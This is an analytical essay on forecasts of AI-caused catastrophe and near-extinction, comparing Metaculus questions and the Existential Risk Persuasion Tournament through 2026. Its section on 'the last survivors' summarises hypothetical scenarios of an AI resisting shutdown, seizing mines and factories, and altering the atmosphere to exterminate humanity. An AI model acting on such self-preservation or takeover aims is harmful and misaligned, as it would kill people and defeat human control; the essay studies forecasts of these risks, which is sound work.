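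Part of the explanation could be the way Metaculus combined individual forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records, and when many of them agreed, it "extremized" the forecast by pushing it further from 50 percent. The rationale is that several well-informed people who each say 20 percent probably have somewhat different evidence, and somebody who had all of it would be more confident than any of them. An invented rule that raises the odds to the power of 1.2 illustrates the effect on a chain. A probability of 24 percent has odds of 24 to 76, or 0.316. Raised to the power of 1.2, that becomes 0.251, which is a probability of 20 percent. The same rule turns 22 percent into 18 and leaves 51 percent almost unchanged. The chain then gives 3.6 percent for an AI catastrophe and 1.8 percent for near-extinction, not far from the published figures.

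That resemblance doesn't prove that Metaculus's formula worked this way, and the forecasters' track records may explain most of the difference. But a lower Metaculus Prediction isn't necessarily evidence that the better forecasters were less worried, because any method that pushes forecasts away from 50 percent will shrink a product of small probabilities. The same method will barely change a conditional forecast that is already near 50 percent.

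In May 2021 a Metaculus employee, commenting as christianM, wrote that the Metaculus Prediction for a catastrophe from any cause was lower than the Community Prediction but higher than the 14 percent or so that Tamay's separate causes add up to, which puts it between about 14 and 24 percent. If it was in the same range in February, the weighted forecast for AI as the cause must have been between 17 and 29 percent, since 3.99 is 17 percent of 24 and 29 percent of 14. The community's 22 percent falls inside that range. The weighted forecast may therefore have given AI the same chance of being the cause, but a lower chance of any catastrophe happening.

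If the better forecasters really were less worried, they may have seen through exaggerated fears. Or the habits that score well on short-term questions, such as expecting the near future to resemble the recent past, may lead people to underrate events that have never happened. The series could not settle this because none of its questions had resolved.

The escalation chance for AI implied by the Community Prediction fell from 77 percent in September 2020 to 51 percent a few months later, and the probability of an AI catastrophe fell by almost half over the same period. The 95 percent question had only 155 forecasts by February 2021, so a modest number of new forecasters could have moved the prediction without anybody changing their mind.

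### Points that nobody collects

Metaculus awards points for accuracy when a question resolves. Under one of the site's extinction questions, a user half-joked that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest possible probability. If humanity survives until 2100, the forecaster gets the points, and if it doesn't, nobody will care about the score. Linch, a forum user, quoted this in reply to Tamay's post and thought that some forecasters took such comments quite seriously. Another frequent user of Metaculus suspected that several people were in fact doing this because it made them feel clever.

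Another commenter, Pablo, found the strategy unconvincing even for a selfish forecaster. He estimated a 6 percent chance that Metaculus would exist in 2100, a 1 percent chance that the forecaster would be alive, and, if both were true, a 15 percent chance that the forecaster would still care about the points. Together, these estimates give the forecaster roughly one chance in 10,000 of benefiting, so "even the slightest concern for accuracy" should outweigh it. Linch replied that the chance of being alive was probably somewhat higher. The strategy would still be unconvincing if that chance were ten times higher, because the odds of benefiting would be only about one in 1,000.

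Pablo's reply works, but it implies that points in 2100 are worth too little to reward careful work as well as too little to tempt anyone into cheating. The only remaining motive is the forecaster's own wish to be right or to look sensible to other users. Pablo also conceded that the argument for shading one's forecasts "may have some force" on questions that resolve sooner, where the forecaster can expect to be around to enjoy the result.

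The strategy would distort the three links of the Ragnarök chain by very different amounts, which makes it possible to check roughly how much damage it did. A catastrophe that only just qualifies leaves nine people in ten alive, so a forecaster seeking points has little reason to lower that forecast. The incentive is much stronger on the 95 percent question. A forecaster might believe that half of all AI catastrophes will reach 95 percent, but care only about futures in which they survive to see their score. Out of 1,000 AI catastrophes, 500 reach the higher tier, and the forecaster survives at most 25 of those. They survive up to 450 of the other 500. "Yes" is then the right answer in 25 of the 475 futures that matter to them, so they should enter about 5 percent instead of 50.

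The community's actual answer was 51 percent. If the typical forecaster had reached that answer by following this selfish incentive, they would have had to believe that about 95 percent of AI catastrophes end in near-extinction. A few people probably did believe that, but it is much more likely that most forecasters ignored the incentive. The objection is more serious for Metaculus's separate question on outright extinction, because nobody would be left to collect if the answer were "yes".

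Linch argued that Metaculus's mistakes are easy to see because it publishes numerical forecasts, while other sources of opinion on these risks may contain larger mistakes that nobody can find. Linch still advised readers to rely more on other sources for such questions.

### Different forecasters and overlapping causes

According to the spreadsheet, the three questions in the AI chain drew 238 forecasts on whether a catastrophe will happen, 244 on AI as the cause and 155 on the 95 percent loss. Presumably at least some of the people who answered the first two questions did not answer the last, and those who think AI catastrophes far-fetched had the least reason to answer it.

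The absence of sceptics from the last question hardly changes the result if the group's probability for each event is the average of its members' probabilities. The group's escalation chance is then an average of the individual chances, weighted by the probability each person gives to an AI catastrophe. A sceptic who puts that probability at 0.1 percent has a hundredth of the influence of someone who puts it at 10 percent. It would matter more if the people who stayed away were those who expect survivable AI disasters, such as wars fought with AI weapons.

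The mismatch causes more trouble when people compare totals. Todd noticed that the overall risk of catastrophe and the sum of the named causes both seemed to be about 14 percent, and asked whether forecasters saw almost no danger from unknown sources. A commenter, alexrjl, advised against reading much into the match, and christianM said the overall figure was actually higher than the sum. Nobody had asked the forecasters to make their answers add up. In a later set of Community Predictions, the six possible causes other than bioengineering already added up to 105 percent.

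A total above 100 percent can be correct, though. Michael Aird, who kept a database of existential risk estimates and commented as MichaelA, gave the example of a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 followed by a biological one in 2060, which would be two catastrophes with separate causes before 2100. Todd had suggested asking directly about causes that weren't on the list, and by the end of 2021 the series had an "other risks" category.

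Tamay combined the rows of his 2021 table by assuming that the risks were independent, so that one catastrophe makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one is then one minus the chance of avoiding them all:

1 − (0.9582 × 0.9582 × 0.9601 × 0.9829 × 0.9943) = 13.85%

He calculated a 2.34 percent chance of near-extinction. He admitted that assuming independence was probably wrong, since one catastrophe could make others worse. He also said the true risks might be higher because the list was incomplete.

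The independence assumption matters more for catastrophe than for near-extinction. The total probability of a catastrophe would be 14.63 percent if no two could occur in the same century, and 4.18 percent if the smaller risks struck only in futures that also contained the largest. For near-extinction the same limits are 2.36 and 1.88 percent, which are close together because AI makes up so much of the total. The chance that a catastrophe of any kind ends in near-extinction is about 17 percent under independence (2.34 / 13.85), but it would be 45 percent if the risks overlapped completely (1.88 / 4.18). The AI figure of 47 percent doesn't depend on the assumption because it comes from a single row.

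After adding the "other risks" questions, Tamay returned to the problem in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*. Using newer forecasts, he put the chance of near-extinction from all causes at 3.67 percent if the causes are mutually exclusive and 3.64 percent if they are independent. He preferred the higher figure because he thought catastrophes probably make one another more likely, as when a nuclear war leads to biological warfare. But if the individual probabilities stay fixed, that tendency lowers the chance of at least one disaster, because the disasters are concentrated in fewer futures. A better reason for preferring 3.67 percent is that humanity is very unlikely to lose 95 percent of its population twice in one century. The two figures differ by only 0.03 percentage points.

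He was more cautious about the forecasts themselves. He wrote that the weighting had done well on events a few months or years away, but that there was little evidence it would do as well on forecasts decades ahead. People who worry about global catastrophes are also more likely to answer such questions and update their answers, which could bias the results upwards. He still guessed that combining the predictions of hundreds of good forecasters was among the best cheap methods available. He also mentioned an alternative, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' predictions, so they can be scored before 2100.

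## 2022: catastrophe and extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast many of the same risks as the people on Metaculus, argued about them and competed for money. Metaculus forecasters mostly worked separately, for points, and never had to defend their numbers to anyone who disagreed. The tournament ran from June to October, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT.

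The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risks, nine in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but this must be a slip, since her tables include answers from 88 superforecasters.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again. In the final stage, participants revised their forecasts once more. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions.

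For each main risk, the organisers asked separately about catastrophe, using the same threshold as the Ragnarök series, and about extinction, which included any fall in the population to below 5,000. They did not ask for the probability that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, so readers again have to divide the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast.

The organisers could score the forecasts for 2030 against events, but for later years they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest got the best scores. The hope is that people who expect others to weigh the evidence carefully will do the same in order to predict their answers. But the method rewards participants only for predicting other people's views. A participant who privately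 put the chance of extinction through AI at 10 percent, and correctly guessed that most superforecasters would say less than 1 percent, would score well whatever she entered as her own estimate. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

### The medians for AI and other risks

Hadshar gives the superforecasters' and AI experts' median forecasts for AI. The escalation chances in the table are ratios of these medians, so they may not match what a typical member of either group believed.

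| AI forecasts | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters: escalation chance | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts: escalation chance | 6% | 22% | 25% |

Even the experts' 25 percent is far below the 47 percent that Metaculus forecasters gave in 2021. Some of the gap arises because Metaculus asked about a 95 percent loss of population, which is much easier to reach than the tournament's threshold of a population below 5,000.

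The next table gives the superforecasters' medians for other risks by 2100.

| Risk | Catastrophe | Extinction | Escalation chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

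The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. This is because they thought an AI catastrophe was nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. Their answers about funding were similarly split. They gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. After the tournament, they gave nuclear risk the largest share of a hypothetical $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

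The pathogen figures are less comparable with the rest. The tournament's funders worried that debating pathogens might spread dangerous information, so the organisers instead asked those questions in a follow-up survey, which most participants answered once and without discussion.

The bottom row needs caution too. The extinction medians for the five separate causes add up to 0.47 percent, less than half the figure for extinction from any cause, while the catastrophe medians add up to 7.98 percent, most of the 9.05. These gaps are much more likely to arise because medians don't add up than to measure the risk from causes that nobody named. If a quarter of forecasters are very worried about AI and a different quarter about nuclear war, their worries can raise the median for extinction from any cause without raising the median for either risk. Taken literally, the gaps would give unnamed causes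 0.53 points of extinction and 1.07 points of catastrophe, and so an escalation chance of 50 percent, far above AI's.

### Why the chance rises with the deadline

The superforecasters' medians imply that an AI catastrophe is 18 times as likely to end in extinction by 2100 as by 2030. The experts' medians imply that it is about four times as likely.

The superforecasters may have expected different kinds of AI to cause the early and late disasters. They gave only a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. An AI disaster before then might involve a weaker system that sets off a nuclear war or helps someone build a pathogen, and wars and diseases tend to leave survivors. A disaster in the 2080s could involve a system able to find and kill any survivors.

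Subtracting the 2050 medians from the 2100 medians gives a rough forecast for the second half of the century alone. The superforecasters' medians rise by 1.40 percentage points for AI catastrophe and 0.35 for AI extinction, which implies a 25 percent chance that an AI catastrophe in that period would escalate to extinction. The experts' medians rise by 7 and 1.9 points, which implies almost the same chance, 27 percent. For 2030 to 2050, the same subtraction gives 4 percent for the superforecasters and 23 percent for the experts.

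The deadline also lowers the early ratios, because extinction may come some years after the catastrophe. Suppose that catastrophes are equally likely in every year from 2023, and that one in four ends in extinction five years later. By the end of 2030, only catastrophes from the first three of the eight years could have ended in extinction, so the measured ratio is three eighths of 25 percent, or about 9 percent. By 2050 it is 21 percent, and by 2100 it is 23 percent. These ratios are close to the experts' 6, 22 and 25 percent, so a delay could account for most of the rise in their figures. It can't account for the superforecasters' 1, 4 and 18 percent.

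There is some evidence that the superforecasters did expect extinction to come late. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, their median forecasts of extinction were 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200 if AGI has arrived by 2070. Those medians place two thirds of the risk after 2100, the tournament's last deadline. The AI experts' answers were 6 and 7 percent, which place nearly all of it before 2100. But the survey did not cover catastrophe, and the superforecasters may have expected catastrophes to come late as well.

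Nuclear weapons and natural disasters are a useful check on this. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' escalation chance rises from 0.2 percent by 2030 to 0.5 percent by 2050 and 1.9 percent by 2100. Nuclear weapons already exist, so their invention can't explain the rise, although arsenals could grow. For natural disasters, the escalation chance falls from 15 percent to 9 percent. An asteroid would be no deadlier in 2090 than in 2029, so the chance should stay roughly constant, and the fall probably reflects the crudeness of the numbers.

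The 2030 figures are the crudest. The superforecasters' median for extinction through AI by then was one in a million, a figure many people use to mean "no". A forecaster who wrote one in 100,000 would have meant much the same, but the implied escalation chance would have been ten times as high. The escalation chance for 2100 deserves more weight because it comes from larger probabilities that people had more reason to think about.

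### Where the two groups disagree

The AI experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their median for AI-caused extinction is 7.9 times as high. Their implied chance that such a catastrophe leads to extinction is only 1.4 times as high. The two groups therefore disagree about extinction mostly because they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

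If the superforecasters accepted the experts' 12 percent for catastrophe but kept their own estimate of the chance that a catastrophe escalates to extinction, their extinction forecast would rise from 0.38 to 2.1 percent, most of the way to the experts' 3 percent. If they instead accepted only the experts' escalation chance, it would rise to just 0.53 percent.

This is not true of earlier dates. By 2050 the groups differ about sevenfold on the chance of a catastrophe and fivefold on the chance that it escalates to extinction, so both steps contribute about equally to the 37-fold gap on extinction. The superforecasters seem to have doubted that AI would be able to exterminate humanity by mid-century, and to have doubted it less for later decades.

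Months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, the institute's main report, describe "minimal convergence of beliefs" and call it puzzling, since participants stood to gain by persuading one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, a journal article on the tournament, also found that neither side had materially changed the other's views. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, wrote in a comment under Hadshar's post that he thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. That dispute is about how powerful AI will become, and someone who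 expects it to stay weak has little reason to consider what a powerful AI would do to the last survivors.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats extinction as one of the most important problems to work on, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts who began the tournament dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the most open to strange-sounding arguments. This could easily have raised their forecasts of catastrophe. But their escalation chance by 2100 is not much above the sceptics', even though effective altruists are very familiar with the claim that a hostile AI would kill literally everyone.

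### The argument over the last survivors

Each team wrote a summary of its members' reasons, and Hadshar quotes these summaries at length. The most common objection to the step from catastrophe to extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is extraordinarily hard. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have perhaps ten thousand members. If only those tribes survived, humanity would still be above the threshold.

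Several teams added that an AI would have no reason to go after such people. An AI trying to avoid shutdown has to deal with people who could shut it down, and villagers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea can't. One team compared them to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would also leave alone. Even a "paperclip maximizer", the field's standard example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into a trivial product, would be unlikely to search every small island for people to use as raw material.

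Other participants relied on human resistance. An AI that tried to take over mines, chip factories and robot plants would need time, and one team listed the armed forces that might attack it meanwhile, from American submarines to the militaries of Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. This argument about escalation is weaker than it looks, because if the armies win early, there is no catastrophe to escalate. Resistance lowers the chance of escalation only if the armies fail to prevent at least 800 million deaths but still stop the AI before it finishes, or leave it too damaged to go on.

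On the other side, participants named many ways in which AI might kill people: self-replicating nanobots, new pathogens, nuclear weapons, control of supply chains, and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. They raised most of these when discussing catastrophe. It would be hard to kill the last 5,000 people with several of them, and one team said that pathogens and nuclear strikes could kill most of humanity but would leave isolated groups that became increasingly hard to eradicate. Unknown technologies, which one team offered as an answer to the difficulty of extinction, are an exception, because it's hard to argue that a technology nobody has imagined could not reach people in the Sahara.

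Some also argued that an AI would need to succeed only once, since a single careless developer could create it. This is a good reason to expect a catastrophe eventually, because every new system is another chance for one to occur. It's less clear that it raises the escalation chance, which is the chance that a particular catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. An AI that kills a tenth of humanity and is then defeated has failed to do that. The argument supports a higher escalation chance only if further attempts follow, perhaps by other systems, against survivors who are weaker than before.

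The teams that imagined extinction as a side effect gave the most direct reply to the remote-villages objection. They suggested that an AI might lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or convert the Earth's matter into computing equipment. Any of these would kill people in remote villages too, without the AI having to look for them or care whether anyone was left.

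Much depends on whether an AI would have to hunt the survivors down or could make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing something else. Remoteness is a strong defence against being hunted, because the last few thousand people are the hardest to find and threaten the AI least, but it hardly matters if the AI changes the atmosphere. An AI could alter the planet this way, however, only if it had enough industrial power and nobody left could stop it. That fits the forecasts, in which escalation is rare among early AI catastrophes and more common among late ones.

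### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

Hadshar also gives medians for the fifth of each group that did best at reciprocal scoring, which means 16 superforecasters and five AI experts.

| Best-scoring fifth | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Escalation by 2030 | Escalation by 2050 | Escalation by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% | 10% | 0.4% | 5% |
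| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 1% | 16% | 8% |

The best-scoring superforecasters rated catastrophe by 2100 nearly as likely as the other superforecasters did, but their median for extinction was less than a quarter of the whole group's. The difference came almost entirely from the chance that a catastrophe would escalate to extinction, which was 5 percent in their forecasts instead of 18. The best-scoring experts' median for catastrophe was a quarter of the median for all AI experts, and their chance of escalation was a third of the larger group's. If reciprocal scores identify the people with the best judgment about the distant future, an AI catastrophe is much more likely to leave survivors than the main results suggest.

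The argument for believing this is that reciprocal scores have sometimes correlated with accuracy on short-range questions. A commenter under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counted it as a reason to prefer the tournament's low figures to those of Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team that was more worried about AI. The commenter also guessed that Samotsvety had thought about the question for longer and had more technical expertise, and stressed that the link with real accuracy was only a possibility.

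Hadshar's reason for doubt is that the superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have won because they knew one another's views. A similar effect could explain why the best scorers among the experts were so unworried, since an expert who thinks 0.4 percent is sensible can more easily guess that most superforecasters will say 0.4 percent.

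The numbers are also erratic. The best-scoring superforecasters' escalation chance falls from 10 percent by 2030 to 0.4 percent by 2050, then rises to 5 percent by 2100. The experts' chance rises from 1 percent to 16 percent and then falls to 8 percent over the same dates. No plausible account of AI explains both sequences. With only five people, each median is one person's answer. The figures for 2100 are less extreme than the others, but they come from the same 21 people.

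### Odds, percentages and earlier numbers

The institute also surveyed the general public, and the results cast doubt on all forecasts of very small probabilities. The public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they saw examples of very unlikely events and gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. A commenter under Hadshar's post reports these medians from the main study.

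The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Percentages may steer people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and somebody who thinks extinction very unlikely may write "1%" because it's the smallest number that comes to mind. Odds make it easier to express smaller probabilities. But people may also infer from a list of freak accidents that the right answer is tiny.

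The format distorts escalation chances only if it affects the two tiers unequally. If it shrank every answer by the same factor, the ratio would stay the same. The effect is probably unequal, because a person who believes that a catastrophe has a one in ten chance can easily say so in either format, while a person who believes that extinction has a one in 10,000 chance is much more likely to round it up to 1 percent. Percentages would then raise the extinction forecast but not the catastrophe forecast, making the escalation chance too high. The effect should be smaller for experts and superforecasters, because they handle probabilities more often than the public does and many experts had settled views before the tournament. It could still be large, though, since the starting factor is 750,000.

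Earlier estimates may also have influenced the answers. The same commenter notes that the background material on AI risk listed seven previous forecasts, four of which were exactly 5 percent, and suspects that the experts were reluctant to stray far from them. A participant who put the chance of extinction through AI at 22 percent thought instead that many people took the highest estimates available, about 10 percent, as the pessimists' position and didn't want to look even crazier by going above it. The first effect would raise sceptics' forecasts, while the second would limit those of the most worried.

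Unlike the Oxford survey, the tournament left data that could show what a typical participant thought about escalation. The institute put the individual forecasts online, so anyone can calculate the ratio between each person's answers on catastrophe and extinction, then take the median. Analyses so far have looked mainly at how widely people disagree on each question. The superforecasters' highest estimate of extinction through AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest, excluding the six who answered exactly zero. The AI experts' estimates were closer together, with all but two between roughly one in 1,000 and near certainty.

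A median of individual ratios would have its own problems. Anyone who gave extinction a probability of zero has an escalation chance of zero, which might be a considered view or just rounding. Some answers were also careless. Participants who commented under Hadshar's post remembered other participants who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and one who forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. The commenters did not know whether the organisers had removed such answers. But calculating each person's ratio would at least show how many people broke the nesting rule by rating extinction as more likely than catastrophe.

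### The questions that have resolved

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the first forecasts against events. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of 172 questions had answers by then, a count that presumably treats the parts of the original 59 questions as separate. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

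Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had done so by more. Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

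| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

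The AI results suggest that the superforecasters expected powerful AI too late. Correcting for this would raise their figures for both catastrophe and extinction. It should also raise the escalation chance for 2050, because systems they had expected after 2050, when they thought extinction was a more likely outcome, would arrive before then. It gives less reason to change the 18 percent for 2100, because forecasters who misjudge when an AI will win a mathematics medal can still be right about whether an AI would search remote places such as the Sahara for survivors.

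The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risk by 2100. This weakens the argument from reciprocal scoring, which relies largely on the idea that good reciprocal scorers are also good at short-range questions. If people who do well at short-range questions are no less worried than people who do badly, that skill can't be what makes the best reciprocal scorers' low estimates credible.

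None of the 38 questions is about what happens after a catastrophe. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether there has been an AI catastrophe by then. The superforecasters put the chance of no AI catastrophe by 2030 at 99.99 percent and the experts put it at 99.65 percent, so if none happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. It will be even less help in judging how often AI catastrophes lead to extinction. A forecaster who thinks 1 percent of them do and one who thinks 90 percent do will both have expected no catastrophe by 2030, so their scores will be almost identical.

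## 2022 to 2026: how the Metaculus estimates for AI rose and fell

Metaculus users have kept answering the Ragnarök questions since the tournament ended. In October 2024 they gave an AI catastrophe a 68 percent chance of escalating to near-extinction. By August 2025 the figure had fallen to 22 percent, and in June 2026 it was 30 percent.

### The weighted forecasts of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the two later tables in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*. They are Metaculus Predictions, like the 2021 figures, which the first row repeats for comparison.

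| Metaculus Prediction | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction through AI | Escalation chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 3.99% | 1.88% | 47% |
| June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |

The forecasts of AI catastrophe and near-extinction fell a little at first, then more than doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. The release of ChatGPT between those dates is the obvious explanation, although the table can't show what changed forecasters' minds. They had come to see an AI catastrophe as much more likely, but their estimate of the chance that one would escalate to near-extinction rose by only four points over the same period.

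AI's share of the probability of near-extinction, summed across all risks, also rose from 83 to 93 percent. The forecast probability of a nuclear catastrophe rose from 1.87 to 2.86 percent, but the probability of near-extinction through nuclear war stayed at 0.06 percent.

The text below the September 2023 table gives totals of about 17 percent for catastrophe and 1.9 percent for near-extinction. The near-extinction total can't be right, because AI alone accounts for 3.39 percent. Both totals seem to be left over from earlier versions of the post. If the risks are independent, as Tamay assumed, combining the table's rows gives 12.2 percent for catastrophe and 3.65 percent for near-extinction.

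The public Community Prediction was far higher than the Metaculus Prediction. One reader calculated the chance of near-extinction from all causes as 12.16 percent using the Community Prediction and 3.66 percent using the Metaculus Prediction. The second figure equals the sum of the near-extinction column for September 2023, so the calculation probably dates from about then. In early 2021 the two aggregates had been much closer, at 2.7 and 1.88 percent for AI. The difference between the weighted 3.39 percent of 2023 and a later Community Prediction shouldn't be read as a change of opinion, because the two figures come from different aggregates.

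### The Community Prediction from 2024 to 2026

Metaculus retired the weighted aggregate in November 2024, so only the Community Prediction covers the whole decline in the AI estimates. Losing the aggregate matters little for ordinary questions. Among questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction. But the aggregate was the easiest way to see whether the forecasters with the best records also lowered their estimates for AI.

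The readings below come from saved copies of the question pages. The storage dates of some copies are misleading. The copy of Tamay's 95 percent question that shows the peak has a storage date in 2025, but its news headlines are from 9 and 10 October 2024. The latest copy of Tamay's question on catastrophe from any cause is also dated from its headlines, to the end of October 2025. A dash means no reading is available.

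| Community Prediction | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI as the cause | 95 percent loss, given an AI catastrophe | Forecasters on the 95 percent question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 24% | 22% | 51% | 155 |
| September 2024 | – | 35% | 65% | – |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 226 |
| December 2024 | – | – | 57% | 230 |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | – |
| About March 2025 | – | 30% | 45% | 241 |
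| Mid-2025 | 35% | – | 25% | – |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 22% | – |
| Late October 2025 | 35% | – | 30% | 304 |
| June 2026 | – | 25% | 30% | 329 |

The first two rows are too far apart in time to show when the estimate rose from 51 to 65 percent. The fall is better documented. It had begun by December 2024 and was mostly over by mid-2025, when Tamay's 95 percent question stood at 25 percent.

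At the low point, AI was briefly no longer the risk forecast as most likely to kill nearly everyone once it had caused a catastrophe. In August 2025 the related-questions list on Tamay's page showed 22 percent for AI and 23.9 percent for the catch-all "other risks". Only 34 people had answered the "other risks" question by October, so its figure deserves little weight, but AI's lead had been much larger in 2021, when its chance was at least six times that of any other risk with a figure.

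By June 2026, Metaculus users had brought the AI figure back to 30 percent, where it had also stood the previous October.

### The three links multiplied

Multiplying the three linked forecasts gives an unconditional forecast for each date that has all three. The June 2026 row uses the October 2025 figure of 35 percent for a catastrophe from any cause. The last column shows the chance of an AI catastrophe with a loss below 95 percent. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

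| Community Prediction | AI catastrophe | Near-extinction through AI | AI catastrophe short of near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2024 | 11.1% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Early 2025 | 13.2% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| August 2025 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| June 2026 | 8.8% | 2.6% | 6.1% |

The forecast for near-extinction through AI almost tripled after 2021 and has since fallen back to its 2021 level. The forecast for an AI catastrophe is still about two thirds higher than in 2021. All of that increase comes from catastrophes that more than 5% of humanity would survive, whose implied probability has more than doubled since 2021.

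The borrowed forecast for a catastrophe from any cause has little effect on the result. If it had moved to 30 or 40 percent by June 2026, the chance of near-extinction through AI would be 2.3 or 3.0 percent, respectively.

Most of the fall since October 2024 comes from the drop in the escalation chance from 68 to 30 percent. That change alone would have lowered the product from 7.5 to 3.3 percent, while the changes in the other two links would have lowered it only to 6.0 percent.

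The first two questions also give the chance of a catastrophe with a cause other than AI. That chance was about 19 percent in both February 2021 and October 2024, so on these figures AI accounts for the whole rise in expected catastrophes over those years. By August 2025 the chance of a non-AI catastrophe had risen to 25 percent. Forecasters may have become more worried about war and disease, or those who gave AI a smaller share of the risk may not have returned to the first question to lower the total.

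### How a few people can move the median

The published figures show how easily the 95 percent forecast could fall, though they don't establish why it did. In the copy of Tamay's question from about March 2025, a quarter of the answers are at or below 13 percent and a quarter are at or above 86 percent. With opinion so divided, few answers lie near the middle, so a handful of people changing their answers can move the median a long way. For example, if 51 of 101 forecasters say 85 percent and the other 50 say 15 percent, a single switch from 85 to 15 lowers the median from 85 to 15 percent but the mean by less than one percentage point.

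From October to December 2024, the median forecast on Tamay's question fell by 11 percentage points, while the mean fell by only 4.5, from 60 to 55.5 percent.

New forecasters could in principle have caused the whole fall. The number of people who had answered rose from 226 in October 2024 to 304 in October 2025. If all 78 newcomers answered below the old median, nobody else changed their answer and every answer counted equally, the median could have fallen to about the 33rd percentile of the old answers. Forecasters disagreed so widely that this percentile could well have been 30 percent or lower. But the same disagreement makes it hard to believe that all 78 newcomers answered below the old median.

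Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight before it takes the median. Users of the site have quoted the formula, which numbers the current forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. With 304 forecasts, the newest counts about 11 times as much as number 226 and about 14 million times as much as the oldest. If Metaculus was still using this formula in 2025, the newest 22 forecasts had about half of the weight and the newest 78 had 92 percent. The Community Prediction on this question would then mostly reflect the last few dozen people who entered or renewed a forecast, although the page reports more than 300.

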